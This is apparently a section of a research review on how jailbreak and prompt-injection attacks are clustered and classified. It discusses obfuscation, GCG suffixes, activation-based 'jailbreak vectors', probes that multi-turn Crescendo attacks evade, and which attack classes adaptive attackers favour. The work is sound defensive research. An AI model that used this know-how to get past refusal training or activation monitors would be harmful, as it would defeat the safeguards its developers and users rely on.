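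Disguised text is fairly easy to find before clustering. A tokenizer stores common words as long pieces and splits unfamiliar strings into short ones. The word "please" is usually one token of six characters, while its Base64 form, "cGxlYXNl", might take four tokens of two characters each. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this ratio of characters to tokens as a filter. It compared plain prompts with reversed text, Base64, Caesar ciphers, binary and leetspeak (which swaps letters for digits), and the average ratios differed strongly for both tokenizers it tested. The t-statistics were above 400, but they also grow with the number of prompts, so they don't show how many prompts the filter would misclassify. The ratio is also a weak signal for requests in Italian or Spanish, which tokenizers handle well, so those need a language detector and a translation.

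Human annotators following the PIAtlas rules decode hidden text before they look for any other technique. The same order makes sense for clustering. The analyst decodes or translates each prompt before embedding it, and records the original encoding or language in a separate column so that it still counts as a tactic.

GCG, an automated search method, adds a string of apparently random words and symbols to the end of a plain request and adjusts the string until the model complies. A sentence encoder will probably place such a prompt near others on the same topic, because the suffix has little meaning for it to encode.

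### When similar prompts work for different reasons

Even when the text is readable, similar wording is weak evidence that two attacks succeed for the same reason. One role-play may work because the model treats the request as fiction, and another because the prompt also dictates the first words of the answer. Researchers who can run the target model can look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

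Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They then took the types that worked well on each of four chat models, all now old, and computed how each jailbreak changed the model's activations:

$$\Delta a=a_{\text{jail}}-a_{\text{base}}$$

Here $a_{\text{jail}}$ is the activation vector for the request with the jailbreak, and $a_{\text{base}}$ is the vector for the plain request. Both come from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The two prompts share a topic, so the subtraction should remove much of the topic information, like the comparison in WildTeaming's extraction step.

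Ball and colleagues reduced these differences to two dimensions with principal component analysis and judged the groups from the plots. Prompts with the same type of jailbreak mostly formed one group. This is expected for most types, because prompts of the same type share a template. GCG prompts also grouped together, even though their suffixes differed from one request to the next, but this may be because the model reacted to the suffixes all being gibberish.

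In the two Vicuna models, related types were also close together, with style restrictions in one region, evil personas in another and fiction in a third. This pattern was less clear in Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, so a map of activations depends on the target model, much as a map of texts depends on the encoder.

They then tested whether the types had something in common. For each type, they averaged the differences into a "jailbreak vector" and subtracted it from the model's activations while the model answered prompts that had succeeded before, including prompts of other types. Depending on the vector and the model, 0% to 14% of the attacks still worked. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, 57% to 71% still worked.

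Attacks that read very differently seem to share a component, but that component may be fairly general. Every successful jailbreak takes a model from refusing to complying, and removing that difference could restore the refusal whatever method the attack used.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which would give 10,500 attempts. They report 10,800, which may include the 300 plain requests. They ran the prompts on five models and trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an attack will succeed. On new prompts from known methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for two models and more than 80% for the other three, compared with 50% for guessing.

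Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data, one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, which they describe as not safety-tuned. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt.

However, the probes may have had a shortcut. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On Ministral-8B, the median was 26%, while one method exceeded 90%. A probe can therefore do well on known methods partly by identifying the method, which doesn't help with methods absent from its training data. Training on data in which every method succeeds equally often would remove this shortcut.

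The two findings are compatible if jailbreaks work in different ways but share a final step, in which the model stops treating the request as something to refuse. Neither experiment shows whether they do. A fix for one attack in a family therefore needs testing on the rest of the family and on a few attacks from outside it.

Escalating conversations are also hard to detect from activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in several kinds of model. But in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that patterns learned from single exchanges don't carry over to Crescendo. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless answers in two versions of Llama-3-8B, and the probes were more than 99% accurate on single exchanges.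 They then gave the models the final answer from each of five successful Crescendo attacks, with increasing amounts of the preceding conversation. As the context grew, the probes classed fewer of the answer's words as harmful, even though the words hadn't changed.

The sample is only five conversations, but the result matches how the attacks performed. One of the two Llama versions had extra training, called circuit breakers, to block harmful output. In its developers' tests, single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. An activation map built from single prompts would probably place these conversations among the harmless ones.

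### Attacks missing from the collection

A better encoder can't recover a tactic that the collection lacks. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject in the same way as their benchmark templates, which makes the two directly comparable. The competitors had to get past working defences, including classifiers and a language-model judge, and could adapt to them. Agent Security Bench (ASB), the largest source of benchmark templates, has almost no obfuscation or social engineering, so the middle column recalculates the shares without it:

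| PIAtlas class | Benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (commands and overrides) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing (imitating a trusted source) | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion (dictating the reply's form) | 8% | 15% | 12% |

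Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The evidence is good for structural spoofing and obfuscation, and leaving out ASB hardly changes it. The evidence is weaker for social engineering, because more than half of the gap between attackers and benchmarks disappears without ASB.

These findings all come from one competition with one kind of target, an email assistant, and Damianakis and Psounis say others should repeat the comparison. The shares also count attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions in the competition achieved their goal. The shares therefore show what people try against a defended system, which may not be what works.

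None of the four agent benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences contains a template with scenario framing. Anyone who clustered only those four would find no role-play family and might conclude that attackers don't use role-play against agents.

Reducing an attack to its text creates other gaps. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents. In many of them, the wording was plain and the attack depended on how the instruction was delivered, such as in an HTML comment that a human reviewer wouldn't see. The sample is small and leans towards AI systems connected to tools, but an embedding of the instruction alone would place such attacks among the most ordinary commands in a collection.

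Labelling a few hundred texts with an existing taxonomy before clustering is an easy way to find which tactics are missing. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark report its share of each class and include attacks written against a live defence. Both additions would also improve collections used for clustering.

### Clusters and expert taxonomies

People designing a taxonomy can include a tactic even if they have only one example of it. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy developed for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The team drafted a tree of categories from existing knowledge, sorted real attacks into it, and split or merged branches until every attack fitted exactly one category. The top level has four branches: rewording that keeps the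 meaning, encoding, explicit commands or personas that override the rules, and the way an attack combines and orders its parts.

This taxonomy, the seven families of *Guarding the Guardrails* and a typical clustering handle difficult cases differently:

| | Clusters of whole texts | *Guarding the Guardrails* | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups per attack | Usually one | As many as apply | Exactly one |
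| Combined tactics | Go to the nearest group | Get several labels | Left out if no tactic dominates |
| Gradual escalation | Rarely forms its own group | Has its own category | Left out |
| Examples needed for a group | Enough to form a cluster | None | At least one |
| Tactics that nobody has listed | Can appear | Need a person to notice them | Need a person to notice them |

Maple and colleagues chose their strict rule so that different organisations would label the same prompt alike and could compare results over time. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the combined and multi-turn attacks that clusters also handle badly. *Guarding the Guardrails* includes both, which makes labelling harder. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques in successful attacks, it found only 26% of the correct families on average, even with the taxonomy in its instructions, and 22% without it.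 It was better at recognising that an attack was under way, with a rate of 78% with the taxonomy and 66% without it. But the test contained only successful attacks, so a system that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%.

Experts can also overlook a tactic that is common in the data. Damianakis and Psounis compared their six classes with earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes. Only 8 of the 29 in their main table have a category for structural spoofing, which appears in 76% of the competition templates. Some of those schemes cover only jailbreaks or predate AI agents, which partly explains the omission. The wider comparison covers 1,488 categories from 44 schemes, and none required a seventh class. This supports the six classes, but Damianakis and Psounis did the matching themselves, and a comparison with published categories can't reveal a tactic that no one has published.

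Clustering can find categories that an expert would not have thought to list, such as the mass-produced insult template in Anthropic's transcripts and the groups of refusals, at least when the tactic is common enough and the encoder registers it. Clusters also help show how far a template has spread. But they often group texts by source, whereas an expert can give one tactic the same label even when two benchmarks word it differently.

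Clusters and taxonomy labels are most useful when each is used to check the other. If a cluster contains many labels, either the encoder has grouped texts by something irrelevant or the taxonomy lacks a category for what they share, and someone has to read them to find out which. A label scattered over many clusters often marks a tactic that can be worded in many ways, like obfuscation on the PIAtlas map. Maple and colleagues handle an attack that fits nowhere in their tree by describing what is new about it, looking for other attacks that use the same trick, and adding a branch only if it makes the classification clearer. Embeddings could speed up the second step, because a nearest-neighbour search can find candidates among hundreds of thousands of prompts in seconds.
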